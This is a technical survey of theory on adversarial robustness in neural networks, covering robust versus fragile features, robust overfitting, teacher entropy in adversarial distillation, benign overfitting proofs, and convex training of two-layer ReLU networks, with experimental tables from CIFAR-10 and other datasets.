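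Li and Li also attacked CIFAR-10 networks by moving an image's representation in a separate reference network towards that of an image from another class. Over four pairs of classes, the attack fooled ordinary classifiers in 54% to 80% of cases with an ordinary reference network, but in only 1% to 11% with an adversarially trained one. Against adversarially trained classifiers, the robust reference could work better. When changing dog to cat, it succeeded in 26% of cases, compared with 15% for the ordinary reference. These results support the claim that ordinary networks fail mainly along non-robust features, and they suggest that the few attacks that still work on robust networks must use robust features.

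### Whether the accounts agree

In both the sparse-coding model and the patch model, the attacker exploits something dense that a small perturbation can change, but the models differ on where it comes from. Li and Li assume that the data contain fragile features which predict the label. Their theorem derives which features gradient descent learns first, and that order depends on how the data match the activation function. In the simulation, the fragile feature is learned first because 2³ = 8 is less than 15. If the smoothed ReLU rose with the fourth power, the comparison would be 16 against 15 and the robust feature would be learned first. With a plain ReLU, the growth rate would not depend on the size of the weights, and an active filter would learn the robust and fragile features together, in a ratio of 2 to 15. That is closer to the CIFAR-10 measurements, where ordinary networks recognise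 both kinds of feature.

In the sparse-coding data, no individual feature is fragile, and the direction Mw\* cannot classify clean examples when the noise is large. Gradient descent creates the weakness by adding a small component of that direction to every neuron. This is proved under the assumption that the label depends on all the features about equally. In the feature-averaging and max-margin theorems, the weakness also comes from training, because each cluster centre is a robust feature and only their sum is fragile. Dense mixtures differ from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because here there are more neurons than features.

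The two accounts also differ on how adversarial training changes the weights. Purification predicts that each neuron's weight vector keeps its main direction and loses a small component. In the patch model, the dominant direction switches from v to the orthogonal direction u. The single-layer experiments on ResNet-34 and the small gain in accuracy on robust features for CIFAR-10 favour purification. MNIST fits the patch model better, since accuracy on robust features rose by 25 points. Both mechanisms can operate in the same network, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributes.

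In both theorems about adversarial training, the trained network has robust test error close to zero, but the networks in the experiments reach only about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Neither data model allows for robust memorisation, in which a network fits the perturbed training examples one by one and does no better on new ones.

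## Proofs about robust overfitting and failed distillation

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on the test set falls late in training while it keeps rising on the training set. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, robust overfitting happens even when training uses multi-step attacks.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, documented robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The common practice was to train a very large network for as long as possible, because this rarely harms accuracy on clean test images. They found that this practice greatly reduces robust accuracy. They also observed double descent in adversarially trained networks, but it did not explain the overfitting. None of the remedies they tried, including regularisation and data augmentation, improved much on early stopping when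 used alone.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and compared which test images each network classified correctly under attack at its best and last epochs. On average, 10.2% of the test images withstood attack only at the best epoch and 3.3% only at the last, so robust accuracy fell from about 45% to about 38%. Without an attack, the last-epoch networks still classified more than 95% of the newly vulnerable images correctly.

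A theory of robust overfitting should explain why clean accuracy survives, and why robust test accuracy first rises and then falls.

### Memorising can cost less than being robust

Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, deal mainly with the survival of clean accuracy. (They also proposed the patch model of robust and fragile features in the previous section.) Their first argument is about network size. They take N training examples in D dimensions and assume that the two classes lie more than 2ε apart. They also assume that some network of moderate size, f_clean, classifies clean examples well but fails under attack. They then build

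f(x) = f_clean(x) + Σᵢ (yᵢ − f_clean(x)) · 1[x is within ε of xᵢ]

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Far from the training examples, f equals f_clean. Within ε of training example i, the f_clean terms cancel and leave the correct label yᵢ, so no attack on a training example can succeed. Because the classes are more than 2ε apart, these corrections never cover a clean example of the other class, and clean accuracy does not suffer. New examples mostly fall outside the corrected regions, where f is as fragile as f_clean.

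A ReLU network can approximate the distance from x to xᵢ with about D parameters, and two more neurons turn the distance into a soft on/off switch. The construction needs about ND extra parameters, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, where N = 50,000 and D = 3,072, that is about 154 million. Real networks can memorise with fewer parameters. In Li and Li's experiments, WideResNet-34-10, with about 46 million parameters, reached 99.6% robust accuracy on the training set.

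By contrast, they proved that for some data distributions that satisfy the same assumptions, any ReLU network that is robust on new examples needs a number of parameters exponential in D. They suggest that adversarial training ends in memorisation because memorising takes far fewer parameters.

The exponential bound is for the worst distribution, and image data may be much easier. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) constructs deep networks that fit the attacked training data almost perfectly and are also robust on new examples, given good, well-separated data and a suitable attack budget. The capacity they need depends on how smooth the target function is. Neither result shows which network gradient descent will find.

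### How a two-layer network comes to memorise

Li and Li's second argument follows the training. Each example has several patches. One contains the signal yαw\*, where w\* is a unit vector and α is the strength of the signal, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The network scans the patches with m filters and raises each response to a power q, which is 3 in their simulation. They take q to be odd and pair every filter with its negative, so the network reduces to

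f(x) = ½ Σᵣ Σⱼ (wᵣ·xⱼ)³

where r runs over the filters and j over the patches. It is a cubic polynomial with no gates left, so it is further from a ReLU network than its description suggests.

The training loss mixes clean and attacked examples. The attack used in training may only change the signal patch, along w\*, and its budget is almost the whole signal: ε = α(1 − 1/√d), up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the dimension of a patch. Training then has three stages:

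1. All the signal patches push the filters along w\*. The largest component u in that direction grows at a rate proportional to α³u² until αu is about 1, when the network fits the clean examples.
2. The component u stalls. If d is 10,000, the attack leaves 1% of the signal, and cubing reduces its contribution to the score to a millionth. The attacked examples are still not fitted, but the push that they give to u shrinks by the same factor.
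3. The training attack does not touch the noise patches, so the network can fit the attacked examples through them. The filters' responses to each example's own noise grow until every attacked training example has the right label.

The third stage is slow because each noise pattern occurs in only one example. It takes N(α/(σ√d))³ times as long as the first stage, or about N times as long if the signal and noise patches have the same norm.

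The final network has almost no clean test error and no robust training error. Its robust test error is at least 50%, because the attack erases nearly all the signal in a new example and the memorised noise doesn't help classify it.

This explains the gap between clean and robust accuracy, but the theorem describes only the final network, so it does not show robust test accuracy rising first. It also assumes an attack that can remove nearly everything that determines the label, and with such a budget, robustness may be impossible for any classifier. If the signal can appear in different patches, an attacker can halve it and add a half-strength opposite signal in another patch. This makes the two classes indistinguishable with a perturbation of ℓ2 norm only about 0.71α.

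The simulation has a similar problem. With 20 examples and 10 filters, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and 98.5% clean accuracy and 17.5% robust accuracy on new examples. But Li and Li set both the attack budget and the signal strength to 10, so the attacker could erase the signal, and no classifier could have exceeded 50% robust accuracy. The run confirms that the network memorises noise, but not that memorising made it fragile.

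Li and Li tested networks of different sizes on real images. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the three smallest versions of a simple convolutional network stayed at 11.7% robust training accuracy because they predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training made them accurate. The two largest versions reached over 99%. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34 widened by factors of 1, 2, 5 and 10 reached robust training accuracies of 64.2%, 79.8%, 97.4% and 99.6%. The gap between robust training and robust test accuracy was large at first and narrowed only for the largest networks. These results fit the claim that robust memorisation needs extra capacity, but most other accounts of robust overfitting are also consistent with that claim.

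### The puzzle of robust teachers

Lee and Chung extended the patch model to explain a failure of adversarial distillation. This method trains a student network on attacked inputs, using the output probabilities of a fixed robust teacher network instead of hard labels. It often reduces robust overfitting, but a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student. In their experiments, a teacher with 73.7% robust accuracy produced a ResNet-18 student with 44.4%, while a teacher with 56.9% produced a student with 55.5%.

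The teacher's overfitting also matters. Distilling a ResNet-18 from an earlier copy of itself reduced the student's overfitting when the copy came from the best epoch, but made it worse when the copy came from the last epoch.

Their explanation is that some training images are too hard for the student to learn robustly. A teacher that is confident about those images forces the student to memorise them.

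### Training images that every network gets wrong

To find such images, they trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, with ten random seeds for each of six training methods. The methods were PGD training, TRADES (a variant that penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked inputs) and distillation from four different teachers. They attacked all 50,000 training images at each network's epoch of peak robust test accuracy. An image counts as unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and as learnable if all 60 classify it correctly under attack. The last column of the table covers the remaining images.

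| Architecture | Unlearnable | Learnable | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 | 21,636 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 | 22,884 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 | 28,693 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 | 32,044 |

The training methods fail on the same images. For ResNet-18, each of the six methods had between 7,511 and 10,464 unlearnable images. If these sets were unrelated, only one or two images would be in all six.

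Lee and Chung conclude that unlearnability reflects the student's limited capacity, because the unlearnable set shrinks from 18% of the images in the smallest network to 3% in the largest. But the other columns show that the learnable set also shrinks in the larger networks, and that the number of images on which networks disagree grows by half. The images also come from the training set, so a large network may have memorised some of them by its best epoch without learning anything general.

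The pattern appears on other datasets too. CIFAR-100 had 14,727 reported unlearnable images for MobileNet-V2 and 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. The reported CIFAR-100 figures for WideResNet-34-10 are identical to those for CIFAR-10, which is probably a copying error. On Tiny-ImageNet, all 30 networks failed on the same 25,391 of 100,000 images.

### A student that cannot use one of the signals

The theoretical model has two orthogonal signals, u and v. Most training examples have a patch yαu, and a few have yαv instead. All other patches are noise. The student is again a sum of cubes, f(x) = Σᵣ Σⱼ (wᵣ·xⱼ)³. To model limited capacity, Lee and Chung keep every weight vector orthogonal to v throughout training. An example with the signal v is unlearnable because its signal patch adds nothing to the student's output, so the student can fit it only through its noise.

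Both teachers in the model are robust and are confident on the learnable examples. The "good" teacher doesn't use v, so it gives the unlearnable examples a probability of exactly 50%. The "bad" teacher uses v and is confident on the unlearnable examples too. The bad teacher is the better classifier, and is called "bad" only because of its effect on this student.

The training attack can change the signal patch only along its own direction. The student ignores v, so the attack has no effect on the unlearnable examples. On the learnable ones it reduces the signal from α to α − ε, which is a small change because the theorem assumes that ε is a small fraction of α. The attack therefore does very little in this model, and memorisation would happen in much the same way without it.

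Lee and Chung proved two dichotomies:

- Adversarial training with hard labels gives a robust test error close to zero if all the examples are learnable. If a few are unlearnable, the error is at least about 50%.
- Adversarial distillation gives a robust test error close to zero with the good teacher and at least about 50% with the bad one.

The student learns u in all four cases. (Test examples always carry the signal u, since the student has no way to classify the others.)

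### Why the teacher's confidence matters

The gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's output is the student's probability for the class +1 minus the teacher's. On an unlearnable example, the student's probability starts near 50%. The good teacher also gives 50%, so the gradient is close to zero, and if the student's output drifts, the gradient pulls it back. With a hard label or a confident teacher, the gradient starts at about one half and stays large until the student fits the example, which it can do only by memorising noise.

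As in Li and Li's model, the student learns the signal first and the noise much later. In between, it has learned u but its noise responses are still tiny, as they are in the case where it ends up robust. The model therefore implies that robust test accuracy rises and then falls, which Li and Li's theorem doesn't show.

The memorised noise harms new examples because the attacker can copy it into them. The ℓ∞ budget ε is smaller than the signal but larger than the noise's standard deviation σ, so the attacker can overwrite a noise patch. If the student has memorised a pattern ξ, adding ε sign(ξ) to a patch of a new example changes the filter's response by about 0.8ε/σ times its response to ξ itself. With the simulation's values, ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.4, this factor is 1.0, so the added pattern has as much effect as the original. The theorem assumes a larger ratio, and cubing increases it further,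 so the added pattern overwhelms the signal. The attacker needs only one memorised example to push every new example towards that example's label, which is wrong for half of them.

The theorem's conditions are far from any real dataset. The dimension d must be at least of order N², which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 images. The number of unlearnable examples can be at most of order log d, or about 22 at that dimension if the constants are 1. CIFAR-10 has dimension 3,072, and 5,217 of its images are unlearnable for ResNet-18.

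### Simulations and tests on CIFAR-10

In the simulation, Lee and Chung used 200 examples in 100 dimensions with 80 filters, a setting that also breaks the dimension condition, but the results still followed the theorem. With hard labels or the bad teacher, robust training accuracy reached 100% and robust test accuracy collapsed as they raised the share of unlearnable examples. With the good teacher, robust test accuracy stayed high at every share.

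They then repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, replacing up to 20% of the learnable CIFAR-10 images in the training set with unlearnable ones. They used two real teachers that an earlier paper of theirs had classified as good and bad. With hard labels and with the bad teacher, the drop in robust accuracy grew with the share of unlearnable images. With the good teacher, robust test accuracy was stable even at 20%, and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, as expected if the student does not fit the unlearnable images. The decline with hard labels and the bad teacher was gradual, whereas in the theorem a handful of examples is enough to cause a total collapse.

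Shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images was a harder test, because it should change the result if the network learns anything useful from them. ResNet-18 reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on the mislabelled images, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely hurt performance. This is strong evidence that networks fit the unlearnable images as if they were noise.

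### Teacher entropy as a predictor

The theory implies that the best teachers should be uncertain about the images that the student cannot learn. Lee and Chung measure this uncertainty by the entropy of the teacher's output probabilities, which for ten classes runs from 0 (certainty) to 2.3 (equal probabilities). The table shows four public teachers, each named after the first author of its paper, and their ResNet-18 students at a budget of 8/255.

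| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Teacher's entropy on unlearnable images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson | 73.7% | 0.87 | 44.4% |
| Rebuffi | 64.2% | 1.58 | 53.5% |
| Gowal | 63.4% | 0.20 | 41.9% |
| Chen | 56.9% | 1.91 | 55.5% |

The teacher's entropy ranks the students perfectly, unlike the teacher's robustness. But this test covered only four teachers, and Lee and Chung already knew which of them worked well. They extended it to 19 public models, estimating the unlearnable set from a single adversarially trained network instead of 60. The correlation between the teacher's entropy and the student's robust accuracy was above 0.9, while the teacher's clean or robust accuracy predicted it poorly.

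The result held across five distillation methods. Students of a teacher with an entropy of 0.06 averaged 40.7% robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and had lost 7.2 points of robust accuracy (measured with PGD) since their best epoch. Students of a teacher with an entropy of 1.88 averaged 50.6% and had lost 0.5 points, although their teacher was less robust (57.7% versus 66.1%).

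Lee and Chung also varied the perturbation budget:

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Student of Chen | Student of Gowal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.2% | 79.5% | 0.7 |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.0% | 65.5% | 6.6 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.4% | 52.3% | 11.0 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.5% | 41.9% | 13.6 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.1% | 35.3% | 12.8 |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when almost no images are unlearnable, as the explanation predicts. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its model assumes the student cannot use v at any budget.

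### Proofs that overfitting can be harmless

Other proofs reach the opposite conclusion. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) showed that a two-layer network can fit every attacked training example, including those with wrong labels, and still have nearly the best possible robust test error. This is called benign overfitting, and it had already been proved for ordinary training.

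In the model, an input is x = yμ + ξ, where μ is the signal and ξ is noise in d dimensions with coordinates of roughly unit size. A small share β of the labels is wrong. The hidden weights start very small, and the output weights stay fixed. Training uses the exact worst-case perturbation within an ℓ2 budget of ε. The theorem covers ReLU and leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs). If the signal is strong enough and the budget is small enough, the trained network's robust test error exceeds β only by an exponentially small term.

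The proof relies on training being nearly linear, so a linear classifier shows the idea. Let w be the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the n training examples. The signal parts add up to a vector of length about (1 − 2β)n‖μ‖ along μ. The noise parts are nearly orthogonal, so their sum has length only about √(nd).

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 examples with d = 1,000, ‖μ‖ = 5, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.5. The signal part of w has length 400 and the noise part 316. A new example lies on average 3.9 standard deviations from the decision boundary, and the attack reduces this to 3.4, so about one example in 3,000 ends up on the wrong side. This matches their simulations, where robust test error settled at the label noise rate of 10%. With d = 18,000, the noise part of w grows to 1,342, the distance under attack falls to 0.9 standard deviations, and about 18% of new examples end up on the wrong side.

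*Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) had earlier proved a similar result for linear classifiers under moderate perturbations. Wang and colleagues object that this proof does not show that the robust training error becomes small, so it is unclear whether the classifier overfits. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) extends this line of work to simplified transformers.

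Zhang, Wang and Arora, in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Training for Shallow Neural Networks* (2024), make no assumptions about the data distribution. They use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If the network changes little, its robust loss on new examples must be close to that on the training set. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, any initialization and enough width, they show that early stopping limits this gap. They improve the bound by smoothing the robust loss, which has kinks because it is a maximum over perturbations.

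This agrees with Rice and colleagues' advice to stop early. But the bound is only an upper limit on the gap, so if it becomes loose late in training, robust overfitting is possible but not proven to occur.

### Which assumptions decide the outcome

| | Li and Li | Lee and Chung | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget compared with the signal | Almost equal | Small fraction | Small fraction |
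| Budget compared with the noise | Longer than a noise patch | Enough to overwrite a noise patch | At most about 1/√n of the noise's length |
| Activation | Power function, cubic in the simulation | Cubic | ReLU or similar |
| Training examples the signal cannot fit | All, once attacked | A few | Those with wrong labels |
| Effect of overfitting | Harmful | Harmful, unless the teacher is uncertain | Benign |

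All three networks memorise noise, and they differ mainly in whether the attacker can exploit it. In the two harmful cases, the budget is large enough to replace a new example's noise with a memorised pattern, and the cubic activation amplifies the response. Wang and colleagues assume that d is at least of order n‖μ‖² and that the budget is at most ‖μ‖. The attacker can then add only a small fraction of any memorised pattern, and the near-linear network does not amplify it.

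Real images seem to fall between the conditions of Lee and Chung's theorem and the benign theorem. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.03, is one eighth of that. If all the variation in pixels counts as noise, this ratio of budget to noise is too small for Lee and Chung's condition, which needs a ratio above 1, and far too large for the benign theorem, which with 50,000 images would allow a ratio of about 1/224.

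Wang and colleagues also see no contradiction with robust overfitting in practice. They point to their particular data model and to experiments in which small budgets prevented overfitting. Lee and Chung's count of only 38 unlearnable images at 2/255 is consistent with those experiments. But the benign model differs sharply from a deep network in how fast it fits the training data. It classifies every training example correctly after the first step of gradient descent, while ResNet-18 takes many epochs to fit the attacked images.

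### How much the deep-network tests support the shallow model

Lee and Chung's work is unusual in this literature because a two-layer model led to testable predictions about deep networks. The experiments showed large differences in the predicted direction. The entropy of the 19 teachers was a better guide than their robust accuracy, and random labels on the unlearnable images did not change the course of training.

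The tests mainly support a simple mechanism in which confident targets on images the student cannot learn robustly lead to memorisation and a loss of robustness. The gradient formula already suggests this without the theorem. The theorem adds that the student learns the signal first, and that memorising a few examples can undo its robustness. The experiments don't test the theorem's more specific claim that attacks work by planting memorised noise in new images. One could test it by checking whether attacks on overfitted networks resemble particular unlearnable training images.

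The entropy result could also arise because some teachers give softer probabilities on all images, and soft targets were already known to reduce robust overfitting. At a budget of 4/255, only 1.3% of the training images are in the unlearnable set, yet the two students differ by 6.6 points, a large effect for so few images. Lee and Chung compared their criterion with the teacher's clean and robust accuracy, but not with its entropy on the whole training set. That comparison would show whether the student benefits specifically from the teacher's uncertainty about the unlearnable images.

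## Exact training by convex optimisation

The proofs on artificial data show that gradient descent can settle on a fragile network even when a robust one exists. To tell whether the fragility comes from the training objective or from gradient descent, one needs the objective's global minimum, which can be computed for two-layer ReLU networks. Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, proved that training such a network with weight decay has the same minimum as a certain convex problem, where every local minimum is global.

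### One linear model for each pattern

The method considers each neuron's gates across the n training examples. In this section, a neuron's "pattern" is the list of these n gates, which records whether the neuron is on or off for each example. (In earlier sections, a pattern lists the gates of all neurons for one input.) As long as a neuron's pattern stays the same, its outputs on the training data are linear in its weights w.

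A network therefore never needs two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight a. If each neuron is represented by the single vector v = |a|w, adding the vectors of two such neurons gives one neuron with the same total output on every training example. Merging them also need not increase the weight decay penalty, which is λ(‖w‖² + a²)/2 per neuron. Scaling w up and a down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so the smallest penalty for a given v is λ‖v‖, and the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths.

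So it is enough to list the possible patterns and give each one two vectors, vᵢ⁺ for a positive output weight and vᵢ⁻ for a negative one. Let gᵢₖ be 1 if pattern i is on at example k and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢₖ be +1 or −1 in the same cases. The training problem becomes

minimise Σₖ L(fₖ, yₖ) + λ Σᵢ (‖vᵢ⁺‖ + ‖vᵢ⁻‖), where fₖ = Σᵢ gᵢₖ (vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻)·xₖ

subject to sᵢₖ vᵢ⁺·xₖ ≥ 0 and sᵢₖ vᵢ⁻·xₖ ≥ 0 for every i and k

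The outputs fₖ are linear in the unknowns, so the problem is convex for any convex loss L. The constraints force each vector to produce its assigned pattern, which makes gᵢₖ vᵢ·xₖ equal to ReLU(vᵢ·xₖ). The result is therefore a ReLU network with hidden weights v/√‖v‖ and output weights ±√‖v‖.

The solver determines the gates by setting which vectors are nonzero, so the gates are not frozen during training. The penalty makes most of the vectors exactly zero, and some optimal solution uses at most n + 1 neurons. The convex problem and the original one have the same minimum if the network has at least as many neurons as that solution.

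### Counting the patterns

For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), three gates could form eight patterns, but a neuron without a bias can produce only six, because it must be on at (1, 1) if it is on at the other two inputs, and off there if it is off at both. The convex problem then has 12 vectors, or 24 unknowns, and 36 linear constraints.

In general, if the n inputs span r dimensions, the number of patterns P is at most

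2 [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, r−1)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The bound is exact for inputs in general position. In two dimensions it equals 2n, so 40 points allow 80 patterns. Biases add a dimension and raise this to 1,562. For 600 images of 147 values each, it is about 10¹⁴³.

Solving the full problem takes time polynomial in n for fixed r but exponential in r. Pilanci and Ergen note that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth unless P = NP, even for two neurons. Exact training is therefore feasible only for data with very few dimensions.

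### Sampling patterns

For larger problems, Pilanci and Ergen suggested drawing random weight vectors, recording the patterns they produce and solving the convex problem with only those patterns. In *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks*, Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) proved that with enough sampled patterns, one more random pattern is unlikely to lower the loss. For 600 examples, their theorem requires about 12,000 patterns to give 90% confidence that the chance of a lower loss is at most 10%. This number grows linearly with n and does not depend on r.

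The theorem does not bound the distance to the true optimum, as the paper acknowledges. Random draws could keep missing a rare pattern that would greatly lower the loss.

In a test on 40 random points in two dimensions, repeated 15 times for each number of sampled patterns, the loss stopped improving at 128 patterns. The paper compares this with an upper bound of 11,239 possible patterns, but that bound is loose. By the exact formula, 128 is at least 8% of the possible patterns, so the test provides little evidence about problems where only a tiny fraction of the patterns can be sampled.

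A network with a lower training loss can also perform worse on new data. Bai and colleagues trained networks on all 11,809 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 8, using squared loss and 24 patterns. They compared a general-purpose convex solver with ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers, which splits a problem into smaller pieces) and with gradient descent.

| Method | Training loss | Test accuracy | Time |
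|---|---|---|---|
| Convex solver | 1.1 | 71.0% | 14,879 s |
| ADMM, 10 iterations | 223 | 98.9% | 802 s |
| Gradient descent | 422 | 98.9% | 74 s |

The solver came closest to the optimum but overfitted badly. With cross-entropy loss it did only slightly worse than gradient descent (98.2% against 98.9%), so the size of the effect depends on the loss. The network that exactly minimises the training objective is not necessarily the best one.

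### Requiring the pattern to hold under attack

The constraints above guarantee the right gates only at the clean inputs. If a perturbation flips a gate, the convex objective can be low while the network's real loss is high. Bai and colleagues therefore require every vector to keep its pattern for every perturbation in the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget of ε, this turns the constraint into

sᵢₖ vᵢ·xₖ ≥ ε‖vᵢ‖₁ for every i and k

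This is the condition the first section used to check whether an attack can flip a gate. Here the solver enforces it for every neuron at every training example.

With the gates fixed in this way, the network is linear around each training example for every perturbation within the budget. Its slope at example k is rₖ = Σᵢ gᵢₖ (vᵢ⁺ − vᵢ⁻), and the strongest attack lowers the margin by exactly ε‖rₖ‖₁. Cheng and colleagues assumed that attacks don't change the gates and accepted some error when they do. The convex problem avoids this error by allowing only networks for which the assumption holds. Because it excludes all other networks, its minimum is an upper bound on the minimum of the original adversarial training problem. The two minima are equal when ε is zero.

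Bai and colleagues also include patterns that only perturbed data can produce, and their sampling procedure adds random perturbations to find them. This seems unnecessary for an ℓ∞ budget, because the constraint implies that any nonzero vector already produces its pattern on the clean data. The vectors for the extra patterns must therefore be zero.

### What the constraint costs

The constraint excludes the two-neuron network from the first section, whose second neuron has an input of −0.05 when the budget is 0.1. Another network could replace it in that case, but sometimes no network that satisfies the constraint performs well.

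Put one positive example at the centre of a circle of radius 1 and 40 negative examples evenly around the circle, with ε = 0.1. The ordinary network

f(x) = 0.5 − |x₁| − |x₂|

needs five neurons, four for the absolute values and one that is always on. Under attack, its score is at least 0.3 at the centre and at most −0.3 on the circle, so it is perfectly robust on these data.

In the convex problem, the boundary of each neuron is a straight line that cannot cross the square of allowed perturbations around any example. The squares around neighbouring negative examples overlap and form a closed ring, so any line that passes between the centre and the circle hits at least one square. Every allowed neuron is therefore on for all 41 examples or off for all 41, and the network reduces to a linear classifier on the training data. A linear classifier fails because its score at the centre is the average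 of its scores on the circle.

The upper bound can therefore be very loose, and the theorem does not limit the gap. The constraint loosens the bound most when examples are dense relative to the perturbation budget. The effect is probably smaller in high dimensions, where a flat boundary can more easily avoid the examples.

### Hinge, cross-entropy and squared loss

The remaining step is to solve the inner maximisation for a particular loss. Bai, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training*, had done this for hinge and squared loss, and the 2022 paper added cross-entropy. With labels of ±1 for classification, the worst-case losses on example k are:

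- Hinge: max(0, 1 − yₖfₖ + ε‖rₖ‖₁)
- Cross-entropy: log(1 + exp(2(ε‖rₖ‖₁ − yₖfₖ)))
- Squared: (|fₖ − yₖ| + ε‖rₖ‖₁)², up to a constant factor

The cross-entropy formula is the same as for linear classifiers, with the slope rₖ in place of w. The factor of 2 comes from the paper's choice of output function. The paper prints the term yₖfₖ with the opposite sign, which would reward wrong answers. For squared loss, the attacker pushes the output further from its target, whether it lies above or below. All three formulas are convex in the unknown vectors, so a solver can minimise them without running an attack during training.

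### Comparison with gradient-based adversarial training

Bai and colleagues first trained on 34 random points in two dimensions with ε = 0.08 and 360 sampled patterns. Robust convex training produced a decision boundary that went around the squares of allowed perturbations, while standard convex training fitted only the points.

The main test used 600 CIFAR-10 images of birds and ships, reduced to 147 values each, with hinge loss and a perturbation budget of 10 (presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale). They sampled 36 activation patterns, which allows at most 72 neurons, and averaged over seven runs. Standard gradient training reached 79.6% accuracy on clean images and 45.6% under PGD attack.

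Convex adversarial training was more accurate on both clean and attacked images than gradient-based adversarial training with FGSM or PGD. It also beat two earlier methods that replace the inner maximisation with a convex relaxation but leave the training problem non-convex. One reached 74.1% accuracy on clean images and 58.7% under PGD, and the other reached 73.4% and 40.5%.

The training losses are more informative than the accuracies. The convex method reached a lower adversarial training loss than either gradient method, even though it searches a smaller set of networks and minimises an upper bound on that loss. The gradient methods must therefore have stopped well short of the optimum. PGD training also sometimes oscillated, which the convex method cannot do because it does not alternate between attack and update.

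The test is small, however, and its 36 patterns are far fewer than the thousands that the sampling theorem requires. The guarantee that no perturbation can raise the loss above the computed value applies only to the training examples. At a new input, the gates can flip as in any other network.

### Penalising the Lipschitz constant

Another way to get robustness is to limit how fast the network's output can change anywhere. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ holds for all pairs of inputs. An attack of ℓ2 length ε can therefore change the output by at most Lε, regardless of which ReLUs it switches on or off. Computing L exactly is NP-hard, but an earlier method finds an upper bound on it by semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimisation over matrices.

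Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, add the square of that bound to the training loss as a penalty. The resulting problem is not convex, so they start from a network trained by some other method. They fix its output weights, each neuron's activation pattern on the training data, and the auxiliary variables in the Lipschitz bound, which makes the problem convex in the hidden weights. After solving it, they update the auxiliary variables and repeat.

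Since the starting network is always one of the allowed solutions, the objective can never get worse. Sampling patterns does not guarantee this, and Yin and Lesage-Landry criticise the method of Bai and colleagues for that reason. In exchange for the guarantee, they give up any claim that their own method finds the global optimum. Their method also does not require the patterns to hold under attack, so the ring of squares in the example above would not be an obstacle.

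They tested networks with 100 hidden neurons on five regression tasks, with ten trials each. The table gives the average reduction in the training objective, compared with stochastic gradient descent for weight decay and with an existing ADMM method for the Lipschitz penalty. Negative numbers mean the objective was worse. For the "half" columns, they kept a random 50 of the 100 patterns and allowed both signs of output weight for each.

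| Dataset | Weight decay, all patterns | Weight decay, half | Lipschitz, all patterns | Lipschitz, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | 23.7% | 14.0% | 5.9% | −27.2% |
| Machine | 9.7% | 5.6% | 7.5% | −10.3% |
| Solar | 3.8% | −3.2% | 3.7% | −4.0% |
| Rastrigin (synthetic) | 3.9% | −13.1% | 3.9% | −109.5% |
| Wine | 1.6% | −75.6% | 5.6% | −101.8% |

Gradient descent could thus have reached an objective up to a quarter lower using only the patterns it had found. The "half" columns cast doubt on sampling, since even patterns taken from a trained network often did much worse than the full set.

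The gains in robustness were less uniform. Yin and Lesage-Landry measured test error on clean inputs and under PGD attacks of size 0.1 and 0.2. For eight combinations of dataset and starting method, their network alone had the lowest median error in all three conditions. These included all three starting methods on the machine data but only one on servo. All the tasks are small regression problems, so the results provide little evidence about image classifiers.

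### Exact solutions, gradient descent and depth

For data with few dimensions, the exact solution removes the effects of initialisation, step size and stopping time, so it can show whether a failure comes from the objective or the optimiser. In Pilanci and Ergen's simplest test, with five points on a line, the failure came from the optimiser. Gradient descent got stuck in local minima when the network had 8 neurons, and reached the optimum more often with 15 or 50.

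The fragility that Frei and colleagues found on clustered data seems to come from the training objective. Their theorem covers every stationary point of the minimum-norm problem, including the global minimum. As the weight penalty goes to zero, the convex problem with hinge loss approaches the same minimum-norm problem, so an exact solver should also return a fragile network.

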